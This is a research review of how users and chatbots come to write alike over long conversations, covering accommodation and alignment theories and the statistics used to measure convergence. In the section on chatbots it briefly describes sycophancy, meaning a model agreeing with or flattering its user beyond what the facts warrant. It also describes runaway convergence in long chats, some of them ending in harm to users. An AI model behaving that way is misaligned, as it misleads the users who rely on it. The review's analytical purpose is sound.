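# Measuring Mutual Entrainment Between Users and Chatbots Over Long Conversations

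## Entrainment in conversation, between people and with chatbots

Entrainment is the tendency of conversation partners to become more alike, or to vary together, in how they speak, feel or think. People who share an office pick up each other's phrases, and a caller who speaks softly often gets soft answers. Psychologists, linguists and speech engineers have studied entrainment for about fifty years under many names, including accommodation, alignment, mimicry, synchrony and style matching. Conversation partners now include chatbots, which are programs that converse by generating text. The person and the chatbot each produce language in response to the other's, sometimes over weeks.

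In this report, a turn is one message by one party. Convergence is growing similarity between two speakers, and divergence is declining similarity. Entrainment is mutual when each side's behaviour changes in response to the other's. This is a stronger condition than similarity, because two speakers can become more similar when only one of them adapts.

### Social reasons for sounding alike

In the 1970s the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues began developing communication accommodation theory to explain why people change their accent, speed or wording from one listener to the next. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) describes how speakers can converge on their partner's style, diverge from it by accentuating the differences, or keep their own style whatever the partner does. People converge when they want the partner's approval and expect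 it to be worth the effort. They diverge or keep their own style when they see the encounter as one between groups and want to assert their group identity, or when they want distance from the partner as an individual.

Divergence is not always unfriendly. A therapist may talk less so that the patient will talk more. That session would score low on a measure of how closely the two match in how much they talk, even though the therapist is doing the job well.

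Speakers may also converge on how they expect a partner to talk rather than on how the partner actually talks. Gallois and colleagues recount a 1982 study by Thakerar and colleagues of pairs with unequal status. The high-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the low-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. By objective measures the pairs diverged, but the speakers thought they were converging. The low-status speakers were adjusting to their stereotype of how high-status people talk. Users could easily do something similar with a chatbot. A user who types clipped commands may be accommodating to an idea of how computers talk, whatever the chatbot has just written.

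*Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) uses "overaccommodation" for adjustment that the other person perceives as more than they wanted, such as needlessly slow speech or simplified vocabulary. It cites an experiment by Edwards and colleagues (2023) in which people gave more favourable ratings to social robots that overaccommodated than to those that underaccommodated, perhaps because they credited the robots for trying. If the same holds for chatbots, user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the chatbot has adjusted too much.

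### Priming and agreements about words

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod offered an explanation that doesn't depend on a social motive. *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004) proposed the interactive alignment model, in which two speakers are aligned when they have the same mental representation at some level. The levels run from pronunciation through words and grammar up to the "situation model", which is each speaker's picture of the who, where, when and why of what they are discussing. Speakers align through priming. Hearing an expression activates a representation in the hearer's mind, which makes the hearer more likely to use that representation when they next speak. Pickering and Garrod take this to be automatic and nearly effortless.

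Much of their evidence comes from a maze game that Garrod and Anderson ran in 1987. Two players in separate rooms looked at the same maze on their screens and described their positions to each other. Some pairs came to describe positions by shape ("upside down T shape"), and others by counting steps from a corner. The schemes were often odd, but both members of a pair arrived at the same one, usually without negotiating it openly.

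People also tend to reuse each other's grammar. In Branigan and colleagues (2000), a confederate read out scripted descriptions of pictures, such as "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" or "the cowboy offering ..." When participants then described their own pictures, they tended to reuse the structure they had just heard, and did so considerably more when the verb was the same. In a follow-up, two speakers described cards to a third person, so they heard each other but did not address each other. They still tended to reuse each other's structures, but the effect was weaker, so taking part in the exchange seems to matter in addition to hearing the words.

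From the verb result and others like it, Pickering and Garrod conclude that alignment "percolates", meaning that agreement at one level promotes agreement at the next. If shared wording helps produce a shared understanding of the situation, then wording might be an early and easily counted sign of that understanding, which is harder to observe.

Shared wording is still an unreliable sign of aligned situation models, since two people can both talk about "John" and have different Johns in mind. People with aligned situation models can also disagree. Pickering and Garrod give the example of an argument over the merits of the Conservative and Labour parties, where the two sides must share an understanding of what the parties are in order to disagree about them.

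Critics objected to the word "automatic" from the start. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004), in *Dialogue processing*, argued that even the most basic steps of speech perception use cognitive resources, so alignment must use them too. Pickering and Garrod (2006) still treated automatic processes as central but discussed the decision not to align, which brings their position somewhat closer to Giles's.

A third idea, between these two, comes from Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996), who studied lexical entrainment, the habit of settling on one term for a thing. In one of their studies, people in different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for a common object, but terms varied far less within a conversation. They proposed that partners form a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way, and that the shared term reflects this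 agreement. The pact applies only to the partners who made it. Speakers shorten their expressions as they repeat them to the same partner, and revise them when the partner changes. If recent exposure alone explained the shared terms, changing partners should make little difference. Psychologists still dispute how partner-specific pacts are.

A hypothetical exchange shows how these accounts differ. A customer writes to a furniture shop that her couch has arrived with a busted leg, and asks when "you guys" are coming to get it. The clerk who answers would normally write "sofa", "damaged" and "collect". If priming is at work, just reading "couch" and "busted" makes the clerk more likely to write them, whether or not the clerk likes the customer. If accommodation is at work, the reply depends on what the clerk wants. A clerk hoping for a good review promises to "grab the couch" on Tuesday, while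 one who found "you guys" rude confirms that the company will "collect the damaged sofa". The friendly clerk might also add "no worries", which the customer never wrote, because the clerk imagines such customers talk that way. Priming by her message would not produce that phrase. If the clerk and customer have formed a pact, the clerk will still write "couch" when she writes again next week, but will write "sofa" to the next customer.

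An experimenter can tell the accounts apart by keeping the customer's words fixed while varying the clerk's motives, or by checking whether the clerk's new words came from the message. With a log of ordinary conversation, a researcher can do only part of the second check.

### Catching a mood

Emotions spread between people too. *New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion* (Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues, 2014) reviews the evidence for what Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson called primitive emotional contagion in 1994. In this account, people automatically copy the expressions, voices, postures and movements of those around them. Copying an expression then affects how they feel, so someone who mimics a sad face becomes slightly sad. As a result, people catch one another's emotions from moment to moment, mostly without noticing.

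A text chatbot has no face, voice or posture to copy, so the theory doesn't readily explain how a user could catch a mood from one. In an experiment that Hatfield and colleagues describe, Hsee, Hatfield and Chemtob (1992) found that what a person *claimed* to feel mainly shaped observers' conscious judgment of that person's emotions, while the observers' own emotions responded more to non-verbal signs. This suggests that written words would inform a reader about a mood more readily than they would pass it on.

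A rival account allows more easily for mimicry through text. Fischer and Hess (2017), in *Mimicking emotions*, argue that people mimic the meaning of an emotional signal rather than the muscle movements, and only when they have some wish to affiliate. They cite work by Hess and colleagues in which telling participants that a person was happy or sad produced matching facial responses, even though the person's face was neutral. Only the words conveyed emotion, but participants still saw a human face. Neither theory settles whether a chatbot's text can produce the same effect, so that needs to be tested experimentally.

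Fischer and Hess also warn that two people may show the same emotion because both are reacting to the same event, without either catching it from the other. This applies well beyond faces. A user and a chatbot discussing a bereavement will both write sad sentences, and the topic alone may explain the resemblance.

### Being close, moving together, growing closer

"Entrainment" can mean several things, even when two speakers clearly resemble each other. Levitan and Hirschberg (2011), in *Measuring acoustic-prosodic entrainment with respect to multiple levels and dimensions*, distinguish proximity (being close), synchrony (moving together) and convergence (growing closer). To illustrate the difference with invented scores, suppose each message gets a score from 0 to 10 for how excited it sounds.

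| | First speaker | Second speaker | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | The two stay near each other throughout |
| Synchrony | 2, 4, 3, 5 | 6, 8, 7, 9 | They rise and fall together, always four apart |
| Convergence | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | The gap shrinks from seven to one |

In the last row, the two speakers move in opposite directions at every step, so they converge while being as far out of synchrony as possible.

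The distinction also matters in real speech. Levitan and Hirschberg analysed twelve recorded conversations, about nine hours in total, in which pairs of Americans played cooperative computer games with a curtain between them. To test for proximity, they compared each speaker with the partner, with people the speaker had never met in the study, and with the same speaker in another session. Speakers were closer in loudness to their partners than to themselves in the other session, which is good evidence that they had changed their normal behaviour. In speaking rate, they resembled their partners more than strangers, but resembled themselves most. The gap in average pitch between partners narrowed from the first half of the session to the second, but partners never became measurably closer to each other than to strangers.

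When one speaker handed over to the other, every feature showed synchrony, with correlations from 0.50 for peak loudness down to 0.15 for speaking rate. Turn-by-turn convergence was much weaker, with a correlation of −0.06 between time and the gap in average pitch. Levitan and Hirschberg discarded the convergence result for loudness because more than one in ten random reorderings of the data also gave a significant correlation. A researcher who reports "entrainment" from these recordings could therefore be reporting a strong effect or almost none, depending on whether the term refers to synchrony or convergence. The games also demanded close attention from both players, and Levitan and Hirschberg leave open whether more casual conversation would show the same pattern.

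### When the partner is a chatbot

People treated computers socially long before computers could hold a conversation. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues argued this under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one of their experiments, people who had just worked with a computer rated its performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. They were being polite to the computer, though participants generally denied that they would do this. Nass attributed the behavior to habit. He argued that words, turn-taking and a role normally filled by a human are enough to trigger social rules, even if the person doesn't believe the machine has feelings.

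Giles and Gardikiotis cite later findings that people also shift their voices toward the synthetic voices of talking devices. In 2023, Giles had asked whether people do this because they like the machines, identify with them, want to look good to them or fear them. In 2025, Giles and Gardikiotis answered that the reason depends on the setting and on what the person already believes about machines.

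At each turn, a chatbot's software gives the language model the text of the conversation so far, usually with developer instructions that the user does not see. The model generates its reply from this input, which is called its context. Something the user wrote forty messages ago can therefore still shape the reply. The model's own earlier messages can too, which gives a chatbot a strong form of self-influence, the effect of a party's earlier messages on its later ones. The context has a maximum length, and when a conversation exceeds it, the software has to drop or condense the older parts. Chatting does not ordinarily change the trained model itself, so any adaptation within a conversation comes from the text in the context.

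Many services also have memory across conversations. The software saves notes about the user or searches old chats, then adds what it finds to the context of a new one. A pet name for a project or a theory about a colleague can then persist for months. Without memory, the chatbot starts afresh each time, but a user who has picked up certain words will bring them back into the context by using them in the first message of the next chat.

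After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further by having people compare possible replies and making the kind they prefer more likely. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, this can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts warrant.

The two human explanations have rough counterparts in chatbots. Context acts somewhat like priming, and training on approval acts somewhat like the desire to be liked, though the model need not desire anything. When a chatbot echoes its user, researchers cannot tell from the echo alone whether context or training produced it.

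### Ten turns or ten thousand

"Long" covers a wide range in this field. Studies of style in everyday chatbot logs follow roughly the first ten turns. *Co-Adaptation in an Ecosystem of Human–Machine Dyadic Interaction* (Beccia and Massaro, 2025) introduces a set of analyses of a longer case, in which a graduate student at a Korean university revised a research paper with ChatGPT once a week for seven weeks, in sessions of 11 to 25 turns. In one of these analyses, Massaro and Wicker found that the two conversational styles grew further apart over the course of the exchange, and suggested that the chatbot's unnatural conversational manner had hindered convergence. Because the case involved a single learner and an old model (GPT-3.5) playing an English teacher, it shows little more than that repeated contact need not produce convergence. The longest records are logs of thousands of messages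 over weeks or months, some of them from people who came to harm.

These effects differ in kind, not only in size, and they develop over different lengths of time. Priming can act from one turn to the next. A pact needs a few exchanges about the same object. A changed opinion of one's family or one's own talents may take weeks, with sleep, work and other people in between. Convergence can also stop after a while. Giles and Gardikiotis cite Brinberg and Ram's (2021) study of new couples' text messages as an example. A trend over ten turns is therefore weak evidence about the thousandth turn, when entrainment could be stronger or weaker than the trend suggests.

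In Pickering and Garrod's interactive alignment model, a pair is stable once what each says fits the other's current understanding. The players in the maze game also had an external check, since a bad description would send somebody to the wrong square. A conversation about whether the neighbours are hostile, or whether a business idea is brilliant, may have no such check. The two parties could then, in principle, keep prompting each other to move further until both were far from where they began. This is runaway convergence, and none of Levitan and Hirschberg's three senses would pick it out. If a user and a chatbot both start at 5 on the excitement scale and both end at 9, they have been close all along and have moved together, but they have not converged. To notice a problem, an observer would need to know where they started, who was responding to whom, and whether anything outside the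 conversation justified the change. The problem for measurement is to tell from the two parties' messages when growing alike is a sign of understanding and when it is the result of a feedback loop.

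## Measuring convergence in writing style

Most measures of writing style count function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations, which carry style more than topic. Someone complaining about a broken couch has to mention the couch, but has some choice in how often to write "I", "the" or "not". People also pay little attention to these words, so they are unlikely to imitate them on purpose. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, note that it is hard to say how many prepositions were in the sentence one has just spoken. Researchers usually count function words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into categories.

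Researchers disagree on what to do with the counts. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) reviews 25 methods for measuring how speakers adapt to each other in text. The review excludes conversations between people and machines, but the chatbot studies take their measures from the same set.

### Comparing two rates

The style matching score compares how often two parties use one category of word. If the category makes up a share *a* of one party's words and a share *b* of the other's, the score is

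1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Suppose 8% of a user's words are prepositions and 6% of the chatbot's are. The gap is 2, the sum is 14, and the score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.857. A score of 1 means identical rates, and 0 means only one party uses the category. Researchers usually average the scores across categories. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) also apply the formula to message length in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, using word counts in place of rates.

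Because the formula divides by the sum of the two rates, the same gap lowers the score more when both rates are low. Rates of 4% and 2% are also two points apart, but they score only 0.667. If neither party uses the category, the formula divides by zero, so researchers often add a small constant to the denominator.

The score is unreliable for short messages. Suppose two people each use about one article in every ten words, and they exchange ten-word messages. The score is 1 if both messages contain one article but 0 if one of them contains none, even though neither person has changed style. Litterer and colleagues cite work by Arnet and colleagues (2024) in which length alone made scores differ by up to 0.15 between messages with about the same true coordination. Pooling all of a speaker's messages gives steadier rates but discards their order, so it can't show whether the speaker's style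 changed over time.

The score is also symmetric, so a change in it doesn't show whether the user or the chatbot moved. It rises from 0.667 to 0.857 if a user's rate rises from 4% to 6% while the chatbot stays at 8%, and also if the chatbot's rate falls from 12% to 8% while the user stays at 6%.

### Responding to the last message

The coordination score that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee use does have a direction. It is the difference between two probabilities:

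P(reply has the feature, given that the message before it had it) − P(reply has the feature)

In a hypothetical set of 100 exchanges, each a user's message followed by a chatbot's reply, 40 of the user's messages contain a negation. Of the replies to those 40 messages, 30 also contain one, a proportion of 0.75. Of all 100 replies, 45 contain a negation, a proportion of 0.45. The chatbot's coordination score is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. A score of zero would mean that the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score that the chatbot used negations less often after the user's negations than it did overall. To get the user's score, a researcher does the same calculation with the chatbot's messages as the prompts and the user's as the replies.

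An ordinary correlation would treat two kinds of mismatch alike. A reply with no article fails to match a message that has one, but if the message is just "What?", it would be odd to count an article in the reply as a failure. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee chose their measure partly for this reason.

Comparing the two parties' scores is risky, however, because each score depends on how often the other party uses the feature. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee show that the coordination score equals the covariance between message and reply (how much the feature's presence in one goes with its presence in the other) divided by how often the *prompting* message has the feature. Suppose the user includes a negation in 40% of messages, the chatbot, which writes at greater length, does so in 80%, and the covariance is 0.04 in both directions. The chatbot's score is then 0.04/0.4, or 0.10, while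 the user's is 0.04/0.8, or 0.05. The chatbot looks twice as accommodating only because the user uses negations half as often. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied the score to both sides of ChatGPT conversations and found higher scores for the chatbot. Without the two sides' base rates, it is hard to know how much of that difference is adaptation.

A score can be positive even when the same screenwriters make up both sides of a conversation. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee computed it for about 220,000 exchanges between film characters, and it was positive for all nine categories of function words they tried. They conclude that coordination has become part of people's idea of what conversation sounds like. A language model trained on human dialogue could reproduce the pattern for much the same reason.

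### Shared words, grammar and meaning

Comparing function words doesn't detect the most obvious kind of echo, in which one party adopts the other's vocabulary. Suppose the furniture customer writes "my couch has a busted leg" and the clerk replies "we will collect the couch with the busted leg". The reply contains eight different words, and three of them ("couch", "busted", "leg") come from the customer. The word overlap is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the token novelty, the share of words that are new, is 62.5%. Blevins and colleagues use token novelty together with the share of proper nouns that a reply repeats.

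Two messages can also share grammar without sharing any words. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) use software to break each message into patterns, such as an adjective modifying a noun. "Busted leg" and "damaged sofa" share that pattern. They divide the number of patterns that two messages share by the number of different patterns found in either, a ratio known as Jaccard similarity. If one message has 10 patterns, the other has 14, and they share 6, there are 18 different patterns and the similarity is 6/18, or 0.33. A difference in length limits how high the ratio can be. A message with 5 patterns can't score above 0.10 against a reply with 50, even if the reply repeats all five.

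To compare meaning, researchers use embeddings, which represent words as positions in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. *Modeling Interpersonal Linguistic Coordination in Conversations using Word Mover's Distance* (Nasir et al., 2019) measures the difference between two messages by how far the words of one would have to move in this space to reach the words of the other. By this measure, "damaged sofa" is close to "busted couch", even though the two phrases share no words. The paper also adjusts for each speaker's general tendency to coordinate.

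Embedding similarity is a poor guide to agreement. "The neighbours are watching you" and "the neighbours are not watching you" differ by one word and would probably have similar embeddings. Any relevant answer will also have an embedding similar to its question's, so embedding measures need a baseline even more than other measures do.

### Comparing a partner with a stranger

Any two English messages will resemble each other somewhat. To find out how much of the resemblance is due to the partner, researchers also compare a message with one from a different conversation, which is called the shuffled baseline. Blevins and colleagues had language models continue conversations between people and added a second baseline, the human speaker's actual reply. The shuffled baseline shows how much similarity to expect without adaptation, and the human reply shows how much a person would produce in the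 same place.

Chen and colleagues combine the shuffled baseline with time. They represent each message as a list of its rates for ten categories of function word, and compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the categories appear in the same proportions. Each user message gets two scores, one against the chatbot message just before it and one against a chatbot message from a random other conversation. They then fit this equation to all the scores:

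similarity = b0 + b1 × own + b2 × turn + b3 × (own × turn)

Here "own" is 1 for the user's own partner and 0 for the stranger, and "turn" is the position in the conversation minus the average position. The full model also includes a separate starting level for each conversation and a noise term.

The static term, b1, is how much more similar a message is to the partner's message than to a stranger's at the average turn. The progressive term, b3, is how much that difference grows with each turn. The remaining slope, b2, is the change per turn in similarity to strangers' messages. Three invented conversations, each with three turns, show how these terms can differ.

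| | Similarity to own partner | Similarity to stranger | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the partner only | 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Closer to everyone | 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Further from strangers only | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.53, 0.51 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Similarity to the partner grows by the same amount in the top two rows and does not grow in the bottom one. Judging by b3 alone, a researcher would see growth in the top and bottom rows but not in the middle one. Chen and colleagues therefore report simple slopes for each conversation as well as b3.

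The middle row is a serious problem when the partner is a chatbot. In a study of one model, the "strangers" are all copies of that model. A user who slowly picks up its general way of writing becomes more like its messages in every conversation, so b2 rises and b3 stays at zero. The method detects movement towards what is particular to one conversation, but subtracts movement towards the chatbot's house style. Chen and colleagues explain a positive b3 for pronouns by saying that users move towards GPT-4o's stable habit of using few first-person pronouns. But the strangers' messages also came from GPT-4o, so such a movement should raise users' similarity to the strangers as well as to their partner. To detect a drift towards house style, a researcher would need another baseline, such as replies from a different model or from people.

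The random choice of strangers adds noise too. Chen and colleagues wrote two versions of their analysis that followed the same sampling rule. The first gave a b3 for users of 0.002 (p = 0.056), just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the second gave 0.004 (p = 0.003). They repeated the second version with ten different sets of random strangers and got values from 0.0028 to 0.0047. All ten were positive and significant, but all were higher than the first version's estimate. Comparing each message with many strangers instead of one would reduce this noise with little extra work.

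### Level, trend and direction

Measures of writing style can address three separate questions: how alike two parties are, whether they are becoming more alike, and who is adapting to whom. Researchers have concentrated on the first. Of the 25 methods in the review by Litterer and colleagues, most measure proximity, or how alike the parties are, and only three measure convergence over a conversation. A measure can answer one of these questions well and not answer another at all.

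The coordination score, for example, can stay constant while two parties grow more alike. Suppose a chatbot uses a hedge such as "perhaps" in 60% of its messages throughout a conversation. Early on, the user hedges in 30% of messages overall and in 40% of those that follow a hedge by the chatbot. Later, the user hedges in 50% overall and in 60% after a hedge. The user's coordination score is 0.10 in both periods, but the gap between the user's overall rate and the chatbot's has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10. The score is the difference between the user's rate after a hedge and the user's overall rate, so a rise that lifts both of the user's rates equally doesn't change it.

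Blevins makes this point about an apparent conflict between her results and those of Chen and colleagues, who found growing similarity on the users' side, while she found no consistent trend in coordination. She also says that speakers who coordinate consistently will converge cumulatively, but that is true only if part of each adjustment lasts. A user who hedges a little more after each of the chatbot's hedges, and then returns to normal, could keep a coordination score of 0.10 for a thousand turns without getting any closer to the chatbot's style.

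Trends also depend on which reply the measurement starts from. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's first reply was unusually close to the user's opening message. When they included that reply, the chatbot's b3 was −0.005 and highly significant, so the chatbot seemed to drift away from its user. When they left it out, b3 was practically zero, meaning the chatbot held steady.

Direction is the hardest of the three to establish from logs. Chen and colleagues run their regression twice, comparing each user message with the chatbot message before it, and each chatbot message with the user message before it. This is better than testing one side, because a chatbot that has already adapted to its user will make the user look accommodating. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so the two analyses differ only in the order of the messages, and they use nearly the same messages. If a user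 moved towards a feature that the chatbot used steadily in that conversation, the chatbot's next reply would also be more like the user's last message, so b3 should rise in both regressions. Chen and colleagues found a rise in only one, which is therefore weaker evidence about who moved than it first appears.

Time-series models offer a more direct approach. Litterer and colleagues suggest vector autoregression, which predicts each party's current behaviour from the earlier behaviour of both. It can separate the chatbot's influence on a user from the influence of the user's own earlier behaviour, and it can include several earlier turns, whereas most existing measures account only for the previous message. However, it can't rule out an outside cause that affects one party sooner than the other. Ruling that out requires changing the chatbot's style mid-conversation and seeing whether users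 follow, as Chen and colleagues say of their own results.

### Shared topics

An answer repeats the question's nouns because it is about the same thing, so this repetition alone is not evidence of accommodation. A chatbot asked how to prune roses, for example, will mention roses. Where language resources allow, Blevins reduces this problem by examining only common nouns with at least one synonym, so that repeating a noun reflects some choice. "Couch" qualifies because the writer could have used "sofa". The filter is imperfect, since a dictionary synonym may not be a real alternative in context.

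Function words depend less on topic, but they still vary with it. Advice uses "you" often, and recipes rarely use "I". The shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this when the stranger is discussing something else. Chen and colleagues did not match strangers by topic, and they attribute the high b1 in conversations about programming to the shared topic. A topic that stays the same throughout should affect b1 but not b3. However, many conversations start broad and then narrow, which could raise b3 too. Choosing strangers who are discussing the same topic would help, but the quality of the match depends on the labels, and two conversations labelled "coding" may have very little in common.

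Another way to control for topic is to make comparisons within one conversation. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared each message with the partner's direct reply and with the partner's next message after that. The later message was probably still on the same topic, but it always showed weaker coordination, sometimes much weaker. Coordination also fell when they shuffled the order of each character's lines within a conversation, so topic alone could not explain their findings.

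These tests work well for quick, turn-by-turn responses but badly for the slow changes that matter in long conversations. If a user adopts the chatbot's favourite phrase on the second day and uses it in every message afterwards, those messages will score the same in any order, so shuffling will make a lasting change look like no response. The tests can also suggest influence where there is none. If a conversation gradually becomes more formal for an outside reason, neighbouring messages will match better than shuffled ones even though neither party is responding to the other. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, acknowledge that no test based on shuffling can separate influence from change over time. Shuffling only among neighbouring turns would help, but it leaves few possible orders to compare.

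### Message length

Longer messages are more likely to contain any given type of word, such as an article or a negation, and they also tend to get longer replies. Together, these two facts can produce a positive coordination score even when neither speaker is influenced by the other's word choice. Suppose half the messages are long and half are short, and every reply is as long as the message it answers. Long messages contain an article 90% of the time and short ones 20% of the time, regardless of whether the previous message contained one. Overall, 55% of replies contain an article. Among replies to messages with an article, 77% do, because most of those messages were long and so were their replies. The coordination score is the difference, 0.22, which is due entirely to message length.

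Gao and colleagues found that this happens in real data. They reanalyzed two collections in which earlier researchers had reported coordination: about 51,000 utterances from US Supreme Court hearings and over 30,000 from discussions among Wikipedia editors. They measured mutual information, which is how much uncertainty about the reply falls once we know whether the message had the feature. In the earlier example of 100 exchanges, where the coordination score was 0.30, uncertainty about whether the reply has a negation falls from 0.99 bits to 0.81, so the mutual information is 0.18 bits. Gao and colleagues then calculated how much mutual information remained among replies of the same length.

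Usually little coordination remained after accounting for utterance length. In the court data, the scores for impersonal pronouns, articles and auxiliary verbs fell to between a fifth and a seventh of their original values. When judges replied to lawyers, the scores for five of the eight categories dropped to practically zero. Lawyers had appeared to coordinate more with judges than judges did with lawyers, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of the judges' power. Differences in length coordination could account for almost all of that asymmetry.

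Some coordination remained. Gao and colleagues shuffled the replies within each dialogue to test whether context could explain it. Context could not explain it in the court data, and the test was inconclusive for Wikipedia.

Controlling for length is essential with chatbots because the two parties write very different amounts. In the sample that Chen and colleagues studied, the median user message had 18 words or word-like units and the median reply had 271. Researchers can measure a feature's rate instead of its presence or absence, but rates from an 18-word message are noisy. They can also compare only replies of equal length, but that requires a lot of data. Gao and colleagues had to pool people by role because most pairs had exchanged too few messages. Litterer and colleagues recommend, among other options, a regression by Xu and colleagues (2018) that predicts the features of a reply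 while controlling for length.

Matching someone's length can itself be a form of accommodation, and the shuffling tests by Gao and colleagues showed that people do it from turn to turn. If a chatbot answers a curt user curtly and so uses fewer hedges, controlling for length treats the drop in hedges as an artefact rather than as part of the adaptation. That is right for a researcher interested in hedges as such, but too strict for one interested in how far the chatbot has adjusted to its user overall.

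### Changing in parallel

Two parties' styles can change in the same direction without either influencing the other. Chen and colleagues found that users said "I" less as conversations with GPT-4o went on, and that people in recorded telephone calls with strangers did the same. They think this is a general effect of warming up. The change looks like convergence if the partner already says "I" rarely, but if the partner is also warming up, the distance between the two may not change.

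One remedy is to take the stranger's message from the same point in another conversation. If all conversations warm up in the same way, the tenth message in one will resemble the tenth in another, and subtracting the baseline removes the effect. Chen and colleagues instead drew the stranger's message from any point in the other conversation and used the flatness of b2 to show that the baseline was not drifting. That check is useful but covers only the average. Matching by position also can't correct for an event within a single conversation, such as news of a bereavement, because no stranger's conversation will have changed at the same moment.

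### Distance and regression to the mean

Perhaps the most natural way to measure convergence is to take the distance between two speakers before they interact and subtract the distance afterwards. A positive result means they have come closer. Sanker and Cohen Priva (2019) argue in *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence* that this method is unreliable for individual speakers.

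Measuring convergence by the change in distance between speakers can give the same result for overshooting as for standing still. A speaker who starts one unit above the partner and ends one unit below has moved two units, but the distance is still one, so the result is zero. Another fault is that speakers who start close together have almost no room to converge, so any random variation is likely to push them apart and be counted as divergence.

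Regression to the mean causes the opposite mistake. Suppose "I" normally makes up 5% of a user's words and 4% of the chatbot's, but the user opens with an upset message in which it makes up 12%. By the next message the user is back to 5%, and the gap between them has shrunk from eight points to one. The user has only returned to their normal rate, but the change looks like strong convergence. People often open with unusual messages to chatbots because they arrive with a crisis or paste in a long document, so this mistake is a real risk.

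Sanker and Cohen Priva tested the method on recorded telephone calls in which most speakers had talked to several partners, measuring typical pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and the choice between "uh" and "um". On all four, the method showed more convergence the further apart two speakers had started, and divergence when they had started close together. They recommend a regression that predicts a speaker's behaviour from how the speaker and the partner each behave in other conversations. The weight on the partner's usual behaviour measures convergence. On the same recordings, this regression showed no effect of starting distance.

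The regression needs other conversations by the same user, which anonymous logs may not provide. It also needs partners who differ, because if every user in a study talks to the same chatbot, the partner's usual behaviour hardly varies and the regression cannot estimate its weight. A researcher would have to include several models, or one model instructed to write in several styles. Where that is impossible, comparison with strangers offers some protection against mistaking regression to the mean for convergence, since regression to the mean will make users seem to approach strangers as well as their own partners. Sanker and Cohen Priva also accept that the distance method can detect convergence across a whole group, so their criticism applies most strongly to claims that one person converges more than another.

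### Who stays to talk

People choose whether to continue a conversation, so the long ones are not a random sample. Suppose half of all conversations have a similarity of 0.7 throughout and the other half 0.5, and the less similar ones all end after five turns. Average similarity will rise from 0.6 to 0.7 at the sixth turn, even though similarity did not change within any conversation.

The simplest remedy is to follow a fixed set of conversations, so that the same ones contribute at every turn. Chen and colleagues came close to this by requiring at least five pairs of turns and looking only at the first ten positions. Of their 1,319 conversations, 1,124 were still contributing at the tenth. They also found a correlation of just 0.011 between a conversation's length and its average similarity, but this doesn't show whether the trend in similarity varied with length. People might leave because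 they felt a chatbot was becoming too much like them, and their conversations could still have the same average as anyone else's. A fixed set of long conversations also only describes people who have long conversations. To learn what would have happened if the others had stayed, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to talk for longer, and even then some would quit.

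## Tests of how far models move toward their users

Researchers can run a conversation with a language model for as long as they need, then rerun it with one thing changed. They can therefore fix the partner's messages in advance, so that if the two sides' messages grow more similar, only the model can have adapted.

### Putting a model in a human speaker's place

Blevins and colleagues had a language model take over one speaker's part in existing two-person conversations. The conversations came from three collections: everyday dialogues written by learners of English, film scripts, and interviews from the American radio network NPR. The model received at least the first five turns, then wrote the sixth and every second turn after it until the end. The other speaker's lines stayed as they were.

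The tests covered sixteen models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, which gave 48 combinations of model and collection. Half the models were pretrained, meaning they had only learned to predict text. The other half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which the developers had trained further to follow requests.

The models' average style matching score on function words was higher than that of a random utterance in 44 of the 48 combinations, and the four exceptions all involved instruction-tuned models. In 62.5% of combinations, the models matched the previous speaker's message length significantly more closely than the original human reply did, and in 79.2% they reused significantly more of that speaker's words. In the everyday dialogues, about 76% of the words in a human reply were new, compared with 66% to 69% for pretrained models and 70% to 76% for instruction-tuned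 ones.

The result for length is less reliable than the others. For all sixteen models, the published length scores are identical for the radio interviews and the film scripts, so one set was probably copied by mistake. As many as 16 of the 30 combinations in which models exceeded the human level come from the interviews.

A model can also get a high matching score without picking up a habit from its partner. Pretrained models scored well on quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many") partly because they seldom used any. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while the largest pretrained Llama model asks "Do you want them delivered?" The model gets the higher score because neither its line nor the customer's contains a quantifier. Only 27% of the human turns had one, so a speaker who avoids quantifiers will match most of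 the time.

### What instruction tuning changes

Tuned models mostly converged less than pretrained ones, particularly in the Gemma family. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to fit closely to the text it is given, while tuning encourages it to add something new. Tuned models also have strong habits of their own, which limit how well they can match different partners. The largest tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47% of its turns. Its average function-word score in the everyday dialogues was 0.493, slightly below the 0.505 for a random utterance.

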